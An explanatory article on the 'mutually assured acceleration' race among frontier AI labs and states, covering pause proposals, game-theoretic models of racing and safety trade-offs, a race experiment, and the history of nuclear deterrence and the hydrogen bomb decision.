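# Mutually assured acceleration: why competing AI labs and states find it hard to slow down

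## What the race argument says

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba in China. Many of their staff think the work is dangerous and going too fast. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the work. They said no company or country had already slowed down because each is "under intense competitive pressure" not to do so unilaterally.

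The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, who have about as much say over the pace of AI development as anyone. The usual explanation for why they asked someone else to slow them down, instead of slowing down themselves, is the race argument, which holds that an actor who accepts the risks of AI will still not slow down because a rival would overtake it. "Mutually assured acceleration" is a name for the resulting situation, in which each side keeps speeding up because it fears the other.

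### Pauses, slowdowns and the hurry

A pause stops a defined activity, such as training frontier models, for a time. A slowdown, or pacing, makes capabilities improve more slowly without stopping the work. People who support one often reject the other. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributed the preference for pacing to "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if someone can invent the technology, sooner or later someone will, so an indefinite pause is not practical. That argument has little force against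 a six-month pause.

A unilateral pause is a pause by one company or state without any promise from the others. A conditional pause begins or continues only if others do the same. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less", since it would mostly change who the front-runner is. They expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai also read the offer as a collective step that laboratories in several countries would have to take at once. A company gives up nothing by making such an offer until the others accept it, so its conditions matter a lot. Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

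The urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models with less and less human work. In its full form, a model would design and train its own successor without people. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point, but by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model the same small exercise of making a training program run as fast as possible. Its models achieved a speedup of roughly 3 times in May 2025 and roughly 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The exercise compares models fairly but does not measure how much faster real training has become. People still chose most of the goals. By September Amodei thought recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry.

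If the best models help to build the next ones, a company that stops for six months may fall more than six months behind, because its rival spends that time working with steadily better tools. The rival's main limit is then compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. In an essay on American and Chinese prospects for 2028, Anthropic called compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models.

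### The premises

Different writers put the race argument differently, but most versions come down to this:

1. Building more capable AI at full speed carries a risk of catastrophe, and the people building it accept that it does.
2. A catastrophe would hit everyone, including those who had held back.
3. The gains from leading go mainly to the leader.
4. No one can be sure that rivals would stop.
5. Therefore no one stops, though everyone might prefer that all of them did.

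The argument requires developers to believe in the danger, whether or not they are right. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will race without facing a dilemma. There is fairly good evidence that many researchers do believe in it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. They estimate a 15% chance of catastrophe when a state races towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Even people who are worried are not certain. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, acknowledged that his concerns could prove moot, most obviously because AI may not advance as fast as he imagines.

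The second premise matters more than it seems to, and writers draw opposite conclusions from it. *Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws the bleak one. In an ordinary market, no one builds a product with a 50% chance of exploding. But in a contest for supremacy, the essay argues, everybody shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, so the rational move is to ignore the risk and treat it as a "cost of doing business".

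A danger to everyone is also a danger to whoever creates it. Ignoring it makes sense only if holding back would hardly reduce the danger, because the rival would build the same system anyway, or if losing the race is about as bad as catastrophe. The Lowy essayist makes the second assumption, claiming that states will see loss of sovereignty as the worse outcome. Roussel and colleagues deny that states must see it that way. They call loss of control a "public cost", one that threatens developer and rival alike, and argue that once a state puts this cost high enough above the value of winning, self-interest favours a moratorium. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that companies, too, can sometimes restrain each other when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome. A shared danger may therefore speed up the race or slow it down, depending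 on how bad the racers think catastrophe would be compared with losing.

It is uncertain how officials will rank the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of falling behind a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. This is a forecast about frightened officials, who may not be reasoning well.

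The size of the gains from leading is also an assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that advocates of racing may overestimate them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most kinds of valuable tasks at least as well as people.) A state that comes second might still benefit from cheap medicines and software that the winner sells or leaks, but it might also be at the winner's mercy. No one has run this race before, and the argument for racing is much weaker if the second-place state does tolerably well.

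Doubt about rivals is the easiest premise to defend. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Even perfect knowledge of what rivals are doing now would not be enough. Writing about arms in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that decision makers cannot bind their successors and that new leaders may want different things.

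### Companies and states

The argument applies to both companies and states, and people often mix the two together. Among companies, a lab with a weaker model loses users to a better one, then finds it harder to raise money for chips, and its engineers have other offers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put AI-linked shares at roughly 40% of the stock market. Martin noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week when their chief executives called for restraint.

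Between states, the stakes are military and economic power. The American fear is that a slowdown would let China take the lead. As president, Donald Trump declared that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the leading US labs told this story first and the administration later adopted it.

People use the race between companies to excuse the race between states, and the reverse. A company says that it cannot slow down because its competitors would not. The obvious answer is a law that slows all of them together, but opponents of such a law cite China. Company leaders have sometimes agreed with them. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that the objection "China will just jump ahead and beat us" was "absolutely correct", though he also wanted to find a way to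 guard against the dangers of American systems. Governments, in turn, infer a rival state's intentions from its companies' plans. When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, this was part of its argument that a unilateral American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. A Chinese official could make the same argument against restraining Chinese companies by quoting Trump.

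Companies in the same country have a government that can bind them all, so if the race argument is right about companies, it is an argument for regulation. States have no such authority above them, a condition that Jervis and other scholars of international relations call anarchy. This is why the race argument relies so heavily on the China objection, without which "no lab can stop alone" would be an ordinary case for a common rule.

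### Which game are they playing?

To conclude from the premises that no one stops, we also need to know how each side ranks the possible outcomes. Two simple games describe the main possible rankings.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the familiar story, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does. So both testify, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. By the same reasoning, an AI lab should race if its rival races, to avoid falling behind, and also if its rival stops, to take the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing in this form to reject it. They argue that racing has dangers of its own and makes opponents more likely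 to race, so it is not in a state's interest.

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which he likes less, but then the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag and would stay if he trusted the others to stay, so the hunt fails only through mistrust. Jervis listed some reasons for mistrust, including that another hunter might misunderstand the situation, lose control of himself at the sight of a rabbit, or suspect a third member of the party. Voicing these doubts makes things worse because it gives the others a new reason to expect a defection.

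Commentators on AI nearly always speak of a prisoner's dilemma, but they often describe something closer to a stag hunt. Martin, for instance, uses the term for companies that will not slow down "without some assurance that the other would not take advantage of that fact". In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, assurance doesn't help, because a player who is sure of the other's restraint does better by exploiting it. Assurance is enough in a stag hunt, where a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too.

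The labs' public offers don't show that they are in the friendlier game, because players in either game would gladly sign an agreement that truly bound both. A lab is in the friendlier game only if it would stay stopped knowing that its rivals had stopped and that no one could catch it cheating. Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would join a verified pause, but they insist on verification because they also consider the incentive to defect quietly "enormous".

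Players are more likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they play it repeatedly, because a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. Soon after Flood and Dresher invented the game, two of their colleagues played it a hundred times in a row and often cooperated. AI companies release models every few months, which looks like a repeated game. But if one of those releases gives a company a permanent lead, the game ends without warning, and its rivals have no later round in which to punish it.

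Jervis thought the most important factor in either game is how much a state loses if it cooperates and the other does not. A state that can recover from being cheated once can wait to see what others do. His example was the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead; supporters believed that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The dispute over pausing AI depends on much the same estimate. People can recommend trusting rivals if they expect a short delay to be recoverable, but not if they expect recursive self-improvement to make any lead permanent.

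### The security dilemma

States have a further difficulty that the stag hunters do not. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make others less safe, even when it has no wish to threaten them. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, but a great power rarely has such a purely defensive option. Jervis used the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade and colonies.

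AI fits the pattern closely. A government may fund a powerful model to find flaws in the software of its own hospitals and power stations before criminals do, but the same model can find flaws in a neighbouring country's software. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply entangled and often functionally identical, so a state can hardly prove that its intentions are defensive. Karl Mueller adds that what a rival believes matters more than what is true, since it may attack AI facilities because it fears a disarming strike that is technically impossible. In such conditions, according to *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, any front-runner quickly looks like a threat to those without adequate assurances. Caution by the leader does not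 necessarily help, because the others can see that it is ahead but have to guess whether it is being cautious.

Miles Brundage thinks that speed makes this worse, because rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps argues instead that the dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when each side is guessing at what the other has, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Her case depends heavily on the race being open, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy.

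### The label

"Mutually assured acceleration" is a descriptive label for the premises above, not an established theory. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance in which neither side can strike first without being destroyed in return. Other writers have coined similar terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety rules to win the AI race, and argues that racing without such rules endangers all sides.

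The comparison with mutually assured destruction (MAD) is loose, because MAD gave both superpowers a reason to hold back, whereas the AI race pushes everyone to keep accelerating. One columnist, writing in 2026 about Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated pause, explained the difference by saying that no one could plausibly imagine winning a nuclear war, while every AI lab and government still believes it can win this contest. The columnist called a unilateral pause "surrender" and suggested that the AI counterpart of MAD might be "mutually assured irrelevance", in which whoever pauses survives, but only as an observer. Irrelevance is much milder than destruction, however, and a company or country that took the risk of catastrophe seriously might well prefer it.

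## A mathematical model of racing

An invented example with two players, companies or states, shows how a higher risk of catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each player chooses once whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. If there is no catastrophe, a player that races alone gets 100 and the other gets 20, while two players that make the same choice share the gains and get 60 each. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both hold back, q if one races, and q + 0.05 if both race, since two hurried projects are slightly more dangerous than one.

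Suppose q is 0.2. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 0.75 × 60 = 45 on average and holding back is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16. Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 and holding back is worth 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and expect 45, although both would get 60 if they held back. The table also shows these calculations for q = 0.5.

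| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2: race | 45 | 80 |
| q = 0.2: hold back | 16 | 60 |
| q = 0.5: race | 27 | 50 |
| q = 0.5: hold back | 10 | 60 |

At the higher risk, a player still does better by racing if its rival races, but it prefers to hold back if the rival does, which makes the game a stag hunt. The change happens at q = 0.4, where racing against a rival who holds back gives a 60% chance of 100, worth the same as the 60 from mutual restraint.

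In both games, a player weighs only the risk that its own entry adds. That risk is q if the rival is holding back, but only five percentage points if the rival is already racing, whatever the value of q. At q = 0.5, a player that joins a racing rival raises the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 55% and triples its own payoff if catastrophe is avoided. It would still join if doing so added 30 percentage points. Standing aside while the other races is the better choice only when q exceeds 0.925. A company can therefore call the race reckless and enter it without contradicting itself, and some company policies rely on similar reasoning.

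In the stag hunt, players need less trust in each other when the race is more dangerous. At q = 0.5, a player should hold back if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. At q = 0.8, being 11% sure is enough, because winning such a dangerous race is worth so little.

These figures favour racing by making catastrophe only 20 points worse than losing. If catastrophe counts as −300, the game becomes a stag hunt at q = 0.1, and once q passes 0.55 each player holds back whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives a general threshold for a similar game in which mutual restraint is worth 0. A 10% risk is enough to make that game a stag hunt if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. How bad losing is doesn't affect this threshold, because a player whose rival holds back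 cannot lose. A reader of the post objected that leaders might value winning very highly, since superintelligence built quickly could save them from dying of old age.

### Trading safety for speed

Developers have options between racing and stopping, such as testing a model for a week or for a month. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first well-known model of this choice. It was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.

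A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, or overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ, the chance that its AI then works. The second team stays behind as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

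With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it accepts defeat or overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.5, compared with 0.35 for staying behind. If enmity rises to 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety. A given lead therefore allows more caution when the rival minds losing less.

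Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. The solution in each case is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. With enmity at its maximum and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
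|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

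The modellers were surprised to find that knowing who is ahead can lead teams to cut more corners. A team that does not know where it stands gains little by cutting corners, because it might have won anyway. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut them. In 2013 the modellers thought that AI researchers were close to the ignorant case, because no one knew how hard the problem was. Developers who publish test scores for every new model are much nearer to the informed case in the last row. This result is sometimes awkward for people who want more openness between rivals, but it concerns only knowledge of who is ahead. The teams in the model make no promises, so the model cannot be used to judge whether it would help rivals to see that promises were being kept.

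A newer model supports the finding about the number of competitors. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources makes AGI both faster and safer below that number, but adds to the risk above it. In this model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should also cause its competitors to slow down, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The players in the two-player example cannot respond to each other, so it could not show this effect.

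### The suicide region

The Lowy Institute essay's claim that a rational state treats extinction as a cost of doing business comes from a formal model. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the player who deploys AGI first with the one who follows. V is the value of the prize, S the follower's share of it, π the probability that the AI is safe, D the damage to each player if it is not, and I the leader's investment. Their expected payoffs are:

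- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on the size of the catastrophe.

Suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe, ruin means a loss of 100 for both leader and follower, the leader invests 10, and the follower gains nothing if the AI is safe. Leading is better than following if the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. With a prize of 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50, so each would rather lead. Doubling the loss from ruin raises the upper limit to 220 but leaves the lower one at 20, so a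 worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone from racing.

A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it believes that its own AI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, deploying first reduces its expected loss from ruin by 10. That offsets the whole investment, so the player will deploy however small the prize. This motive grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may also be the most eager to build it first.

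The result depends on the follower facing the same risk of ruin as the leader. This happens because the model assumes that the follower's rival will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same precautions. The comparison leaves out the option in which both wait and neither loses anything. Dziuda explains her firms' behaviour in the same way. Since a catastrophe would hit them in any case, they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. If so, the model explains why a race is hard to leave, but it is weak evidence that two states could not agree to leave together, because it assumes that one of them will go on.

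*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, restores the missing option. In its game, the first country to build AGI gets a prize worth A and the second gets one worth B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, where x is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With prizes of 100 and 20 and x at 0.25, the gain is 20, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 20, and mutual care is stable if c is above 20. Against a rival that accelerates, a country still does best to accelerate, because it will lose c regardless. Tan's conclusion therefore holds when the rival accelerates but not when the rival is careful.

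The two approaches lead to different predictions about a "warning shot", an AI disaster bad enough to frighten everyone but not to end the race. Tan expects it to change little by itself, since it only raises the players' estimate of D. In the RAND game, a higher estimate of the harm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which an agreement would hold. The two governments would still have to reach that agreement, and a frightened government might instead decide that it should win the race before its careless rival does.

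Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which a state should pause even while its rival races. They assume that racing carries the 15% risk mentioned earlier and that a state that pauses may still win, but more slowly and safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, a joint pause is stable under their formulas if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a state to pause alone, catastrophe has to be at least 8.9 times as bad. The second threshold is much higher because a lone pause lowers the overall risk only from 15% to about 12%, since the rival will probably win.

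When one state is well ahead, the same model produces a situation called "Subversion". The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees its only chance. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader moved just fast enough to prevent this, but a state that can only race or pause doesn't have that option.

### The Manhattan Trap

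People who want the United States to race usually argue that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give this advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival, but argue that under these assumptions racing is a mistake.

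Their first reason is the risk of war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces, the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. A state can race without much risk of attack only if its rival has not noticed what is at stake, cannot see the project, or expects to win. But a rival that had not noticed would not be racing, and enormous data centres are hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety. Spying makes the leader's position worse, because the rival can either steal the work and erase the lead or, if it cannot, has more reason to attack.

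The second reason is loss of control. An advantage is decisive only if capabilities jump faster than rivals can copy them, and a jump that fast leaves little time to develop ways to control the system. The third is that whoever controlled a system able to defeat foreign armies could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly argues that Aschenbrenner, who feared lasting totalitarian rule, gave too little weight to the possibility of an American dictator.

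Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

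The conclusion depends on the figure of 2 for racing alone. A state that expected to build superintelligence safely, escape attack and keep its constitution might put that figure well above 10, and it would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think such a state mistaken, but they do not prove it. Katzke and Futerman also give an example of a state that races rationally. It thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction, it builds. It would hold back if an agreement could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%. The paper is most persuasive against people who think both that superintelligence would decide everything and that trying to get it first is the cautious course.

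### One prize, one round, one mind

All these models simplify, and most have a single prize that goes mainly to one winner. In the two-player example, if the sole winner got 80 and the loser 40, the prisoner's dilemma would end at a risk of 25% instead of 40%. In Roussel and colleagues' model, letting the loser keep 30% of the prize cuts the threshold for a joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Firms could share the prize through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to distribute very large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such clauses to Armstrong and colleagues' model and finds that, before a clear leader has emerged, they can in theory produce complete safety and leave every firm better off. It also finds that firms gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous.

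Someone has to enforce the sharing of the prize. In Tan's model, with the numbers used above, the leader would wait as long as is best for the two players together only if the follower got about 45% of the prize. The alternative is to make the leader deposit a sum equal to twice the damage of global ruin, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Tan admits that no company or state could afford this. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that such remedies need a coercive authority that does not exist, and proposes a voluntary fund for safety research, paid for out of the gains from the race.

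Treating the race as a single round is another simplification. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American and Chinese race as a series of interactions, and Abraham and colleagues have a repeated version of their game that ends when someone builds AGI. In the repeated game, both countries promise to go carefully, and if either cheats, both accelerate for good. Suppose cheating raises a country's expected prize by 20 but brings a shared loss of 10, so that the country would cheat in a single round. Suppose also that in each round before AGI arrives, mutual care earns each country 2 more than mutual racing, and racing alone earns 5 more. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in any round, both countries keep the promise. If the chance is one in two, the promise breaks because too few rounds are likely to remain for punishment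 to deter cheating. Such an agreement would be easiest to keep while AGI still seemed far off, which is also when governments feel the least need for one.

Everyone in these games also knows the risk and agrees on it. But if one player in the first example thinks that q is 0.2 and the other thinks it is 0.5, the optimist races whatever the other does. The pessimist, knowing this, races too, because racing now gives it a payoff of 27 instead of 10. One confident player is enough to start a race that the other regards as a disaster. Uncertainty about the technology, however, can make pausing easier. In Roussel and colleagues' model, doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 2.2, because cutting corners becomes a less reliable way to win.

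Finally, the models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government also competes with the opposition in a presidential election every four years, and may prefer a policy that helps it win to one that serves the country in the long run. Players can also do more than race or wait. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a role-playing exercise in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator judged made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. A single afternoon's exercise proves little, but none of the models above includes a move like blocking exports.

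### An experiment with 338 people

Models show what rational players would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race online in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split them if they were level. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

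Under these rules, a pair that always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. A pair that always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each if the maximum risk was 60%, and about 7 each if it was 90%. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference in how often they chose Unsafe. Participants' scores on a separate test of risk appetite also did not predict how they played.

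The rival's behaviour predicted it much better. When the players were level and one had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. These patterns seem to fit the race argument, but they are correlations, and the researchers found them only after their planned tests had failed.

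Each player's setback also affected only that player, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. A private risk should deter players more, since they can avoid it by playing safely, so it is discouraging that raising it from 60% to 90% made so little difference. A closer test would let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. It would show whether people still play safely when they could lose everything because of the other player.

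## Nuclear deterrence and the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

The Cold War is the closest historical example of a race in which one side's choice could ruin both. The United States and the Soviet Union built enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other but never used them against each other. Some writers on AI want to copy the threat of retaliation that held them back, but that threat deterred the use of the weapons and did little to stop either country from building more.

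### How mutual assured destruction works

A country that wants to deter a nuclear attack needs forces that would survive one. Submarines are especially useful because an attacker would have to find and sink all of them at about the same time. Bombers, buried silos and missiles on trucks make the attacker's job even harder. Deterrence also requires the attacker to expect the victim to strike back with whatever is left. Retaliation would come too late to save anyone, so a leader might not order it, but even a small chance of losing dozens of cities is a strong reason not to attack. If both countries have forces that would survive an attack and cannot shield their cities, neither can gain by striking first.

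The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, a point he says people often misunderstand. North Korea has a population 7% the size of America's and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

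Missile defences can upset this balance. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them. The remaining 50 could still destroy dozens of cities. If the attacker has defences that stop 80% of incoming warheads, only 10 get through, and a reckless leader might accept that. The same defences would be little help if the attacker had instead waited to be attacked, since 200 of the 1,000 warheads would get through. Missile defence therefore helps most when its owner strikes first, so a rival has reason to see it as a threat. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the superpowers agreed to defend no more than two sites each, deliberately leaving most of their people exposed. The United States withdrew in 2002. According to Fearon, Russian worries about American defences and the withdrawal seem to have contributed to new Russian weapons that missile defences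 cannot stop, including a nuclear-powered torpedo.

MAD did not limit the size of the arsenals. The American arsenal grew from about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 to about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet arsenal grew from a handful in 1950 to roughly 40,000 in 1986. In the 1960s, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara estimated that about 400 one-megaton warheads reaching Soviet targets would be enough for deterrence. Many of the warheads beyond that number were short-range battlefield weapons, but fear of a first strike also drove the growth. The country in the example above could get 50 warheads through again by building 5,000 instead of 1,000, but its rival would then have to worry about a first strike with 5,000.

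Deterrence may not fully explain the peace, which may also have depended on luck. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many Americans had expected. Some American physicists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. That October, the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against the programme.

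Six of the members thought that the United States should never build the weapon, whatever the Soviets did. They argued that if the Soviets built and used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for a comparable reply. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought a serious violation would be visible, because outsiders could detect a test without inspectors. The majority were proposing a unilateral pause, while Fermi and Rabi were proposing something closer to a conditional one.

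President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Participants recalled that he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said they could, replied that the United States had no choice. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb design in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful type in 1953 and a full design in 1955.

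Truman asked what the Soviets could do, but he also needed to know whether they would hold back if the United States did, and how much it would matter if they did not. They probably would not have held back. Andrei Sakharov, who started work on the Soviet bomb in 1948 and helped to design it, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. But Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in the 1970s that the United States could safely have waited, because its atomic arsenal was far larger and it would have had time to catch up after a Soviet test. If York was right, the race argument was right about what the rival would do but wrong about how dangerous it was to let the rival go first. The superpowers never tried Fermi and Rabi's pledge, so no one knows whether it would have held.

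Few scientists left because they lost the argument. Fermi and Hans Bethe had both opposed the hydrogen bomb, but they worked on it. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst in the late 1950s and later a famous whistleblower, believed that his father, an engineer who designed factories, was the only person who had resigned from the programme over the bomb. His father kept the reason secret.

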